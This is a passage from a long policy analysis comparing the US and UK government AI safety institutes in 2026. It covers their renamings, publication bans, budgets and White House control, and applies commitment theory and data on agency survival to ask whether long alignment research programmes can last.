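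The institute can still publish its methods. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments by 22 February on draft guidance. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in planning an attack. Outside researchers can use guidance like this to improve their own tests, but not to find out what the government has learned about a particular model.

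The pause applied to evaluations, but it would also matter to any alignment research the institute did. AISI's alignment team can publish its open problems for outsiders to take up, but researchers at an institute that needs White House permission to publish cannot count on doing the same.

### A new name and a second set of managers

The autumn renaming was part of a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. By 12 October, the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the June 2025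 renaming, this one did not give the institute a new mission.

Control over the institute was changing more than its name did. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate policy across the government. The plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House became public on 12 October. Reuters, citing a report by The Information, said they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

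In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months before, which would be around April. If this is right, the White House already had a share in running CAISI when Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing. The informal reporting line that became public in November, when staff were asked to answer to a White House office, looks like a further step in a months-old arrangement.

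Critics told ABC News that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cyber-security to biological weapons, and alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope for institutions like this one is that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will make policy. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that the administration's contradictory impulses on AI regulation, and its openness to outside interests, undermine trust in its ability to oversee the risks. An institute that works more closely with the White House is more exposed to both political interference and this loss of trust.

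The critics have evidence of muting, because White House officials stopped the reports. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders would struggle to notice one now, since there are no new reports to compare with other people's tests.

Supporters of the move expect it to bring the institute prominence and perhaps money. Their best argument is that the institute had little influence when it was further from the White House. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders who could influence the president. Good findings are of limited use if the people making the decision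 haven't read them, and the institute's officials would at least be easier to consult if they worked in the White House.

The evidence on funding is weaker. The administration asked Congress for a large increase in the institute's budget, but it prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, when the closer relationship had barely begun.

Even if the supporters are right, the move may mainly benefit evaluation. Its stated purpose is to bring the institute's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The people making those decisions want to know about the latest model within days, so research that might produce an answer in 2029 is of little use to them.

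### The institute's money

The administration's budget outline of May 2025 proposed cutting NIST by $325 million, though MacKenzie noted at the time that it kept funding for AI research. Congress did not adopt the cut and gave NIST $1.85 billion for the financial year that ended in September 2026, according to a letter to members of Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026). The total included $55 million for NIST's work on AI, of which $10 million was for the institute.

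Published figures for the institute's budget range from $10 million to $84 million because they measure different things.

| Amount per year | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The appropriation for financial year 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation; ABC News |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan | IFP; Transformer |
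| $26 million | The estimated cost of a limited version that runs basic tests | IFP |
| $27 million | The administration's request for financial year 2027 | IFP |
| $84 million | The estimated cost of everything the AI Action Plan asks of the institute | IFP |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. The loan predates the June 2025 renaming and covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Because the loan ended in September 2026, the institute's working budget will fall by about a third unless Congress raises the appropriation or NIST finds money elsewhere.

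The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain differ. ABC News puts the institute's budget at an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much. If AISI has around $85 million, its budget is 8.5 times $10 million and 5.7 times $15 million. Both figures for the institute are correct, but $15 million is the better guide to what it could spend in 2026, and $10 million to what Congress has agreed to provide.

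Unlike the other figures in the table, the two largest are a request and an estimate. The request for 2027 consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI, and Congress does not have to grant it. The $84 million estimate comes from IFP, which wants the institute to grow. IFP based it on the number of staff each task would need, at about $350,000 a year for each technical specialist, including overheads. At that rate, the $15 million budget would pay for about 43 specialists, with nothing left for computing.

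### Why the British institute kept growing

AISI has also had trouble keeping leaders, but it has filled the director's job each time and continued to publish, and its budget is rising. In the autumn of 2026, when the British government was promising AISI another £120 million, the US institute had no permanent director and no permission to publish test results.

Party politics, the most obvious explanation, fits the events of early 2025 better than those of 2026. Labour came to power in 2024 wanting stricter AI rules than the Conservatives had wanted, while Trump came to power wanting fewer than Biden. The US institute lost its first director and much of its original agenda in early 2025. But the removal of Burns, the ban on reports and the plan to move senior officials all came more than a year after the election, under the same president and commerce secretary. The quarrel with Anthropic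 and the alarm over Mythos are more immediate causes. A rule that protected a research body only at elections would not have covered most of these events.

Differences in law explain even less, because neither institute has its own statute. If anything, the American one had slightly firmer support, since Congress specified a sum for it, while AISI depends on how its department divides its budget. Transformer argues that a bill in Congress to codify the American institute would make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. That is plausible, but the comparison with Britain cannot confirm it, because AISI has grown without such protection.

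Size probably did matter. By the summer of 2026, AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transferring three senior people seriously weakens an organisation with a few dozen specialists, and a small body has less to offer the rest of the government. But size may itself result from political support. The £100 million that Sunak's government provided at the outset may have helped AISI become useful enough for later governments to keep.

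Demand for security testing rose in both countries after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In Britain, much of the work went to AISI, which was already the government's main office for advanced AI and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, the June order gave a large part of it to the Treasury and two security agencies. This qualifies the view that ministers defend what they need, because they may need the testing but not the particular body that does it. The US government had other agencies with the expertise and standing to take over. Transformer found that, in the reports published with their new models, Anthropic and OpenAI credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, although some of CAISI's work may have been secret.

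Closeness to the head of government is harder to blame for CAISSI's failure to publish, because both institutes moved closer in 2026. CAISSI had stopped publishing its results by November, yet Burnham asked AISI to publish its warning letter that month. One difference is that the British transfer was formal and appeared in an official document, while the American arrangement was informal and became public through the press. Another is that Burnham wanted the warning to be heard.

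Comparing only two countries can't show how much each of these factors contributed. The US institute had a less sympathetic government, a smaller budget and stronger rivals than the UK institute, and any one of these might explain the different outcomes. The leading AI companies are also American, so a critical test result is more awkward for Washington than for London. A larger US institute might have kept its director and its publications, or it might have attracted more political interference because it mattered more.

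The American record also offers less evidence about alignment research than about testing, because the US institute never had a long-term alignment programme that political change could interrupt. It did keep at least one person who could build such a programme. Christiano was still its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, after two presidents, three directors and a change of mission.

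## Theories of why governments break long commitments

Neither institute has yet run an alignment programme for long enough to show whether a government would see it through. Economists and political scientists have studied why governments break long commitments in other policy areas since the 1970s. Some trace the problem to the order in which people make decisions, which would affect even a government that never lost an election. Others trace it to elections, or to rivalry between legislators and presidents.

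### The commitment problem

Suppose a government wants able researchers to spend five years on one question. It promises them five years of funding, so they turn down jobs at companies and choose an approach that will produce little before the fourth year. In the third year a new AI model causes alarm, and the minister wants the researchers to test it, or wants to spend their funding on something else. The promise was meant to get the researchers to join, and they already have, so the minister loses little by breaking it.

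Researchers can foresee that a government may break a long commitment. Some will work elsewhere, and those who join have reason to pick questions they can answer within the period they trust the commitment to last. Because of this commitment problem, the government gets less long-term research than it could have had by binding itself, even if no minister ever breaks a promise.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the general argument, for which they later shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. They imagined two periods. In the first, people act on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second, those actions are in the past, so a government that looks for the best policy from then on ignores the effect its choice had on earlier expectations. A plan made in advance would take account of that effect, which is this term in their mathematics:

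(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

Here π₂ is the government's policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ are people's decisions in each period, X₁ and X₂ are the functions that determine those decisions, and S is the overall result for society. The part before the multiplication sign is how much the expected policy changes people's first-period decisions. The part in square brackets is how much society gains or loses from that change. Unless one of these two parts is zero, a government that makes the best choice at each step gets a worse result than one that could commit to a policy in advance.

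"Rules Rather than Discretion", a 1977 paper by Kydland and Prescott, uses patents as an example. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors would invent less if they expected this. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that companies in the 1970s were not investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls later. Researchers who avoid a five-year project are in much the same position as those companies.

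The government in the model considers the whole future at every step, so short-sightedness does not cause the problem. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on political conflict either. As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that are slow to change except in an emergency, and they suggested a two-year delay before new tax or monetary rules took effect. The equivalent for research would be a rule requiring ministers to give two years' notice before ending a programme.

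The problem is milder in some respects for research funding than in their cases, and worse in others. A government can withdraw a patent and still have the invention, but if it stops a research programme halfway, it may have very little. The remaining cost also falls each year as the result gets closer, so a government whose aims haven't changed has a growing reason to finish. It would stop only for some other reason, such as an emergency or a new minister who values the work less.

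Nobody can be sure what research will find. A government that ends a programme because the approach has failed is using its money well, but outsiders may find it hard to tell this from a broken promise. A minister who wants to break a promise can also claim that the research was failing.

### Moe on political uncertainty

In Kydland and Prescott's model, a government has trouble binding itself, whereas the political scientist Terry Moe described politicians who want to bind others. Nzelibe's *Partisan Conflicts over Presidential Authority* opens with the line "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others," which sums up Moe's view.

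In a 1989 chapter on the American bureaucracy, Moe argues that a group in power gives up some control over the public agencies it designs so that its opponents will have less control later. The group can design an agency however it likes, but it does not own the agency. Its opponents may win next time, and they will then have every right to wreck what it built. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) lists the methods Moe had in mind, including detailed laws that fix what an agency must do, a staff of professionals who guard their independence, and limits on political oversight.

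These protections make the agency worse at its job, which the group accepts in exchange for safety. The group's opponents usually have a say in the design too. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, Moe thought they would demand structures that hinder the agency and let politicians interfere with it. A law to protect an AI institute might therefore contain provisions that could weaken it.

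The theory depends on laws being hard to repeal, as they are in the United States, where a bill can fail at many points. In a parliamentary system like Britain's, a new majority can pass a new law fairly easily. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that politicians in such systems protect a policy in other ways, such as delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely, and organising the beneficiaries to resist changes.

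De Figueiredo questioned whether uncertainty about elections leads politicians to cancel each other's programmes. In his model, chance determines which of two groups is in power, and that group can cancel the other's programme or leave it alone. If one cancels, the other retaliates whenever it can from then on. If each group values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, two evenly matched groups can keep a truce as long as each gets at least 55% of the benefit it would have from running its programme alone. If one group wins 80% of the time, the figure rises to 82%, because the stronger side has less to fear from retaliation. De Figueiredo also found that when one side usually wins, only the weaker side will accept the drawbacks of insulating its programmes against later cancellation.

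This argument usefully corrects Moe, but it may not apply well to AI institutes. A truce requires each party to have programmes that the other could cancel. By 2024 the Conservatives had created the AI Safety Institute (AISI), but Labour had no such institute of its own to protect in return. The two parties may simply have agreed about AISI.

### Lewis on Congress and the president

Moe's account does not fully explain why insulated agencies last. A group that may lose power can insulate an agency, but its opponents could remove the insulation after they win. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, argued that the insulation lasts because Congress and the president have different interests.

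In one account, Congress insulates an agency from presidential control mainly when legislators disagree with the current president or expect to disagree with future ones. It also does so when frequent policy changes would themselves be harmful, as with interest rates. In the late 1930s, Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways because "Transportation should be no political football". Congress can create an agency by law, give its heads fixed terms, require members from both parties, or let it bypass the president's budget office. A president may accept such limits because they will also bind later presidents.

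An insulated agency tends to do what the middle of Congress wants, and those preferences change more slowly than presidents do. The agency is therefore protected both because legislators rarely want to close it and because passing a new law is difficult. Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer, but he assumed that their policies were closer to what Congress wanted and did not measure this. Researchers also dispute whether Congress insulates agencies more when the president's opponents control it. *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design* (Lewis 2018) replies to two critics on this question.

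One of the devices has since become much weaker. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, 2026). A fixed term would probably not protect the director of an AI institute from a president who wanted to remove them, but Congress can still create a body by law and specify its tasks and funding.

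### An institute created by executive decision

Both AI institutes began without any of these protections, and each theory has different implications for them.

If Kydland and Prescott's argument holds, the damage to the institute would begin before any politician acted against it. Researchers would judge its promises by what a minister could do later, and would plan only as far ahead as they trusted those promises. Sunak's conditional promise to fund AISI for the rest of the decade would have reassured them only as far as they expected later governments to want to fund it too.

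Moe's theory implies that an institute like AISI is most at risk when its founders' opponents take office, and that founders who expect to lose will try to protect it beforehand. Sunak announced AISI when his party was far behind in the polls, but did not establish it in law. That counts against a simple reading of Moe, but it fits what he and Caldwell wrote about parliaments. AISI's fund for outside researchers comes closer to the kind of protection they expected, since the researchers it pays now have an interest in its survival, though alignment researchers are a very small constituency.

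Lewis argues that a body created by executive decision follows the president, and that legislators who dislike the result will want to write its duties into law. Members of Congress who began questioning the US institute's silence in August 2026 behaved roughly as he would expect. Budd, who asked the White House to let the institute publish again, belongs to the president's party, so the disagreement was at least partly between branches of government.

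### The case against insulation

The most basic objection is democratic, because voters can judge a minister who cuts a research programme but cannot vote out the director of a body that no minister controls. Chief Justice Roberts made the constitutional version of this argument in the June decision, writing that the trade commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Lewis, who studies why insulation works, also warned that if the agencies that survive are those a president cannot direct, each president will inherit a less manageable government than the one before.

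Justice Sotomayor replied in her dissent that Congress had designed such agencies to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, the ABA Journal reports. That is a strong argument for protecting test results from politicians who would prefer different ones. It is a weaker argument for protecting a research budget, because how much to spend on alignment, compared with hospitals or defence, is a political choice that no expert can settle.

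Insulation can also preserve a mistake. Alignment is a young field, and researchers have already had to revise their methods. If a law in 2019 had committed an institute to the original version of debate for ten years, its staff might have been stuck with that version even after others described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. The detailed mandates in Moe's theory carry the most risk of this, since they protect an agency by fixing what it does. A law could instead protect the money and posts and let researchers choose their questions, but it would then protect a poor research team as much as a good one.

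The last objection is that insulation may not protect the budget. A minister who cannot direct a body or take credit for its work has less reason to defend its funding when the Treasury wants savings. Berry and Gersen, in *Agency Design and Political Control*, found that the number of political appointees at the top of an agency affects how it responds to politicians when it distributes federal money. Politicians may well lose interest in an agency that has stopped responding to them. An institute with a fixed-term director and a yearly budget could be independent enough to do long-term research but have nobody in government willing to fund it.

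These objections apply more strongly to some forms of protection than to others. A promise to honour grants already awarded commits little money and expires when the grants do. A permanent body with a detailed mandate is much harder to justify in a field that changes this fast.

### How usefulness can weaken a programme

The rival view is that ministers defend what they need. Lewis's theory is partly similar, because the agencies he describes last partly by producing what legislators want. But those agencies need to satisfy Congress as a whole, which changes its mind slowly, while a minister may need an answer within the week.

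Ministers' demand for quick tests could protect an institute while gradually weakening its long-term research. After an alarming incident, ministers ask for tests, and the institute lends some of its alignment researchers to the testing team. The tests go well, so ministers defend the institute, increase its budget and expect the same speed next time. Managers hire more testers but still cannot easily send the borrowed researchers back. Fewer people work on the theoretical programme each year, although nobody has cancelled it and it may still have a budget line and a page on the website.

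If a series of reasonable requests erodes a research programme, there may be no single decision for a minister to defend, as there would be if the minister cancelled it. The researchers would probably notice the change long before anyone outside the programme did.

Testing can also help alignment researchers, because it gives their institute access to the newest models and a reputation that helps it recruit. A director with a large enough budget can keep a team out of emergency work. An institute can therefore be useful to ministers without harming its long programme, but someone senior has to be willing to refuse ministers' requests, and that person is usually also responsible for keeping ministers happy.

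### A minister's choice

Suppose a minister expects to stay in her post for two years. She can start a five-year theory programme at £2 million a year, or pay £2 million once for a six-month evaluation of a new model. A successor would run the programme for its last three years.

The evaluation would find flaws worth £6 million to fix, a net gain to the public of £4 million. If the theory programme runs to the end, it has a one-in-four chance of producing a method worth £100 million. Its expected value is then £25 million and its cost £10 million, an expected net gain of £15 million. If the successor cancels it after two years, the public will have spent £4 million on papers worth £1 million. Any money saved buys other things worth exactly what they cost.

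The politicians also care about credit, measured here in points. The minister gets 3 points for a quick result and 1 for launching a programme. The successor would get 8 points for a breakthrough, so a one-in-four chance of one is worth 2. He can get 3 by cancelling the programme and spending the remaining £6 million on a project of his own.

| Outcome | Minister's credit | Successor's credit | Net gain to the public |
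|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month evaluation | 3 | 0 | £4 million |
| Theory programme, successor continues it | 1 | 2 | £15 million |
| Theory programme, successor cancels it | 1 | 3 | −£3 million |

If the successor cares only about credit, he cancels, although the public would be £18 million better off if he continued. A minister who also cared only about credit would choose the evaluation whether the successor continued or cancelled.

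The commitment problem appears when she has some public spirit. Suppose she values each £1 million of public gain at a quarter of a point. If she trusts him to continue the programme, it is worth 4.75 points to her and the evaluation is worth 4, so she starts the programme. If she expects him to cancel it, it is worth only 0.25 points, so she chooses the evaluation. The public would gain on average from the programme if the chance that he continues it were above 39%, but she starts it only if she thinks that chance is above 83%.

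Researchers' expectations make this worse. If they expect a cancellation and choose safer, shorter questions, the chance of a breakthrough might fall to one in ten. The completed programme would then be worth no more than it cost. The successor's expected credit for continuing would fall from 2 points to 0.8, which would give him more reason to cancel.

Now suppose the successor loses 2 points if he cancels, because of a law or the anger of partners who had contributed money. He would then continue the programme, so the minister with some public spirit starts it. The minister who wants only credit still chooses the evaluation. Insulation can therefore help a programme last without giving every minister a reason to start one.

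Too large a penalty can keep a programme going when it should stop. If the researchers found after two years that their chance of success was only one in 50, the successor ought to stop. With a penalty of 2 points he still would, but with a penalty of 3 he would carry on and waste £6 million. Useful results along the way can also persuade him to continue. If the programme also produced tests worth 1.5 points to him, he would continue without any penalty, though the researchers might then spend more time on the tests.

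### Predictions

The theories differ on when programmes end and what protects them, so evidence from other public bodies and research programmes can count against any of them.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment problem | Researchers with less secure funding choose shorter projects, or leave, before anyone makes a cut | They choose similar projects whatever the length of their funding, and leave only when the money stops |
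| Moe | Bodies are most at risk when their founders' opponents take power; a law protects them better in the United States than in Britain | Most closures and cuts happen under the government that created the body |
| Lewis | Bodies that Congress has insulated from the president last longer, because Congress likes what they do | Insulated bodies end as often as others, or Congress itself ends them while it still supports their work |
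| Political usefulness | Bodies that do urgent work survive without legal protection, but their long programmes shrink | Governments close useful bodies as readily as others, or long programmes do as well beside urgent work as away from it |
| Case against insulation | Protected bodies keep outdated agendas or lose their budgets | Protected bodies change direction when the evidence does, and keep their funding |

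The American events of 2026 count against Moe's theory as a full explanation, because the worst of them came more than a year after the change of president. Testing the prediction about usefulness requires evidence on staff and projects inside each body as well as figures on closures, because a body can survive while its long-term research shrinks.

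## Statistics on how long public bodies and ministers last

Political scientists have been counting closures of public bodies since the 1970s. Their figures give a rough idea of the odds that an AI institute will still exist in seven years. They are less useful for predicting whether it will still be doing the same research, because most of the studies track organisations rather than the work done inside them.

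### American agencies

Scholars long assumed that government bodies almost never close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 that existed in 1923, only 27 had disappeared by 1973, or about 0.3% a year.

Kaufman compared only two years, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 that appear in the US government's official manual, and recorded when each one ended. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 had ended. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but it is 59%, as *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly reports.

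The agencies in Lewis's main analysis existed for a combined 6,477 years, and an average of about 3.9% ended each year. This is a hazard rate, the probability that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Lewis used a statistical model to estimate how various conditions raise or lower this rate.

Agencies established by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those established by executive action. An agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since the agency's defenders then had no branch from which to protect it. War more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganise the government to fight.

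In 2025 the US institute had no statute, a president from the opposing party, and a Congress that agreed with him. Multiplying Lewis's estimates gives it about seven times the yearly risk of termination faced by an agency with a statute, a friendly president and a divided government. It still survived as an organisation, which is unsurprising because seven times a small yearly risk can be below 50%.

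The evidence that an agency's size affects its survival is weak. The Wilson Quarterly reported that smaller agencies were more likely to disappear, but Lewis's main measure of size was only whether an agency had its own line in the budget. Agencies with their own line had about a 13% lower risk of disappearing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Risk and age

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises for some years and then falls. They argued that politicians wait at first because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, and they need time to find out whether it is failing or ignoring their wishes. An older theory held that the risk falls every year as the agency builds up clients who will defend it.

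They tested this on Lewis's data, leaving out temporary agencies. In their year-by-year model, the risk in the fifth year was about twice the risk in the first. It is much less certain when the risk peaked, as their estimates range from the second year to the twelfth, depending on the model.

Both the UK and US institutes turned three in November 2026, so a seven-year programme that began now would probably run through some of the years when they are most likely to be closed. Carpenter and Lewis also found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, which they attribute to the short-term cost of closing one.

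### British bodies

*Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) follows 723 British arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008, using the government's annual directories. On average, about 7.4% ended each year, at a median age of ten years.

| Study | Bodies | Number | Ended | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US organisations existing in 1923, compared with 1973 | 175 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% |
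| Lewis | US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 426 | 251 (59%) | 3.9% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | The same, without temporary agencies | 398 | 227 (57%) | 3.6% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | British arm's-length bodies, 1985 to 2008 | 723 | 420 (58%) | 7.4% |

Legal form mattered in Britain too. Non-ministerial departments and executive public bodies, a group that includes the Medical Research Council, had a yearly risk of closure about 46% lower than advisory committees. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies that represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that a government loses credibility with investors if it closes a regulator. An AI institute might have similar protection if companies or foreign governments relied on its test results.

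British public bodies were no more likely to end under a government far to the left or right of the one that had created them. The researchers had expected a change of party to matter more in Britain than in the United States, because a new British majority faces fewer obstacles. *Agency termination in the UK* also found no effect of political turnover in the "bonfire of the quangos" of October 2010, when a new coalition government announced a large cut in the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be on the list for abolition or merger, and a body's age also made a difference.

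Greasley and Hanretty offer several possible reasons. British governments may not design bodies to serve their own party. The parties may also be keeping a truce like the one in de Figueiredo's model. Or bodies may adapt to each new government enough that closing them would be pointless. The last explanation, if right, would be bad news for long research programmes, because an institute could survive several governments by dropping whatever work each one disliked.

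*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) did find a political effect among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies are parts of departments that deliver a particular service under their own chief executive, and they have less independence than the bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's sample. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the agency was getting a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. Agencies that depended less on government grants were somewhat less likely to close.

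These findings can both be true. Greasley and Hanretty compared the positions of whole governments, while James and colleagues also looked at changes of minister, and a minister may want to stand out from a predecessor in the same party. AISI is an ordinary part of a department, so it fits neither category of public body. But it is about as close to ministers as an executive agency is, and it is often in the news. By this account, any new minister puts it at risk, with or without an election.

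Sweden provides some evidence against relying on legal protection. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, and argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the insulation that earlier governments gave them.

### What counts as an ending

The British rate is almost twice the American one partly because the researchers counted differently, so British bodies may be no more fragile than American ones. Lewis treated an agency as ended if it closed along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name or a transfer of the whole agency to another department was not enough by itself. Greasley and Hanretty also counted mergers, splits and renamings, arguing that people's trust in a body attaches to a particular name and record. Advisory committees, which Lewis left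 out, make up nearly half of their data.

AISI has survived every change since 2023 under Lewis's rule. Its name and remit changed in February 2025 but it stayed in the same department, and in July 2026 it moved departments but kept its name. Under the British rule, the original institute arguably ended in February 2025, three months before the alignment team published its first agenda.

The samples also fit AI institutes poorly. Lewis excluded research institutions, such as the National Institute of Mental Health, and offices too small to appear in the official manual. Lewis might have excluded the US institute, a small unit within a research agency, on both grounds. Greasley and Hanretty did include research bodies, but few of these resembled a technical team competing with companies for staff.

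### Associations and causes

The halved risk of agencies with a statute may overstate how much a law would protect an AI institute. Part of this effect is surely real, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone. But Congress tends to pass laws for agencies that many of its members support, and those members would probably have defended the agency even without a statute. Lewis adjusted for war, unemployment, party control and whether the agency had a budget line. He had no direct measure of an agency's support, so the estimate may include the effect of that support as well as the effect of the law.

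The same problem affects the comparison of legal forms in Britain. Executive bodies generally have more staff and money than advisory committees, which makes them more expensive to close. Greasley and Hanretty could not find reliable data on budgets and staffing, so they could not separate the effect of an organisation's legal form from the effect of its size.

A change of president is easier to interpret as a cause, because agencies have little influence on who wins elections. Even so, the effect in the American data does not carry over to British changes of party, and an estimate from 1946 to 1997 may not describe a more polarised period. If failing agencies were no more likely to close, as the finding about performance targets indicates, the closures were probably not just a way of getting rid of bad agencies.

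### A seven-year programme at a constant risk

Suppose a research programme needs seven years, and each year there is a 10% chance that something ends it. It has a 90% chance of getting through each year it reaches, so its chance of finishing is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

If the research is worth nothing until it is complete, the public can expect to receive 48% of its value. The figure is higher if each completed year has equal value by itself. The first year's work has a 90% chance of being completed, the second year's 81%, and so on, and the average over the seven years is:

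(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷) ÷ 7 ≈ 67%

The table repeats the calculation for other rates, including the averages for American and British bodies.

| Yearly risk | Chance of finishing seven years | Expected share of the value, if each completed year counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (Lewis's agencies) | 76% | 86% |
| 5% | 70% | 82% |
| 7.4% (Greasley and Hanretty's bodies) | 59% | 75% |
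| 10% | 48% | 67% |
| 20% | 21% | 45% |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much a team could gain by dividing its work into pieces that are useful on their own. At a 20% risk, this would more than double the expected value. AISI's alignment team does something similar by publishing separate problems that outsiders can work on. Research on debate may be harder to divide, because a half-finished safety argument does not provide half the safety of a complete one.

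The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that surviving one year does not affect the chance of surviving the next, but politics is less regular. A programme might face only one danger, an election at the end of its third year, after which a new government has a 52% chance of cancelling it. Its chance of finishing is still 48%, but the expected share of the value is 70%. If the election came at the end of the sixth year, the share would be 93%. A programme that starts just after an election can therefore deliver more than one that starts just before, even if both are equally likely to finish.

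An average can also hide large differences between programmes. Suppose half of a group of seven-year programmes face no risk of ending early and half face a 20% risk each year. The average risk in the first year is 10%, but about 60% of the programmes finish, compared with 48% if all faced the same 10% risk every year. The average risk falls over time because the fragile programmes end first, even though no individual programme becomes safer. This may explain some of the late decline that Carpenter and Lewis found.

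A second programme adds much protection only if its risks are largely independent of the first's. If two teams work on the same problem and each faces an independent 10% risk, there is a 73% chance that at least one will finish. If both teams belong to one institute and the main risk is that a minister closes it, the second team adds little protection.

### Ministers

James and colleagues found that new ministers close their predecessors' agencies, so it matters how often ministers change. Changes of government are an incomplete guide to this, because Huber and Martinez Gallardo (2008) showed that many ministers keep their jobs when a government ends and many others lose them while it continues. Berlinski, Dewan and Dowding (2005) used survival methods to study the risk that British ministers would leave between 1945 and 1997. They related this risk to the minister's personal and political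 characteristics and to the characteristics of the government.

British ministers commonly stay in a post for about two years. Prime ministers averaged the same between July 2016 and July 2026, when five served. Turnover was faster at the science department, which was created in February 2023 and abolished 41 months later. It had three secretaries of state, not counting maternity cover, or one every 14 months. Three people are too few to establish a typical tenure, but they were responsible for AISI for most of its existence.

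A seven-year programme that begins under a new minister will go through three changes of minister if ministers change every two years, and six if they change every 14 months. If each new minister has a one-in-ten chance of ending the programme, it has a 73% chance of surviving three changes and a 53% chance of surviving six. Longer ministerial terms would therefore help a research programme even if ministers became no more patient.

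### What a reorganisation costs

A programme can also lose time when a government moves it. The Institute for Government has estimated that creating a new department costs about £15 million in the first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity while staff adjust. Large mergers can cost far more, and the hundreds of millions of pounds that Dunlop mentions are at the upper end of the range.

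Reorganisations are sometimes worth these costs. According to the Institute for Government's *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), the most effective of the previous 30 years were those with long-term policy and administrative goals. But such goals are seldom a prime minister's main reason for reorganising.

These estimates are for whole departments, and there is no equivalent for a research team. Suppose each reorganisation delays a team's work by three months. Britain has had four rounds of departmental changes since 2016, so a seven-year programme might go through two. If both affected its own department, it would lose six of its 84 months, or about 7% of its working time. A 5% yearly risk of closure would reduce the programme's expected value by 18%, more than twice as much. On these assumptions, reorganisation harms a programme more by leading to closure or driving people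 away than by delaying its work.

### Programmes inside surviving bodies

Republicans in Congress promised in 1994 to close three science agencies in the Department of the Interior, and they succeeded with two. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, while most of the National Biological Service's staff and work moved to the third agency, the US Geological Survey. The two would both count as closures in statistics, although much of the biological research could continue at the Survey.

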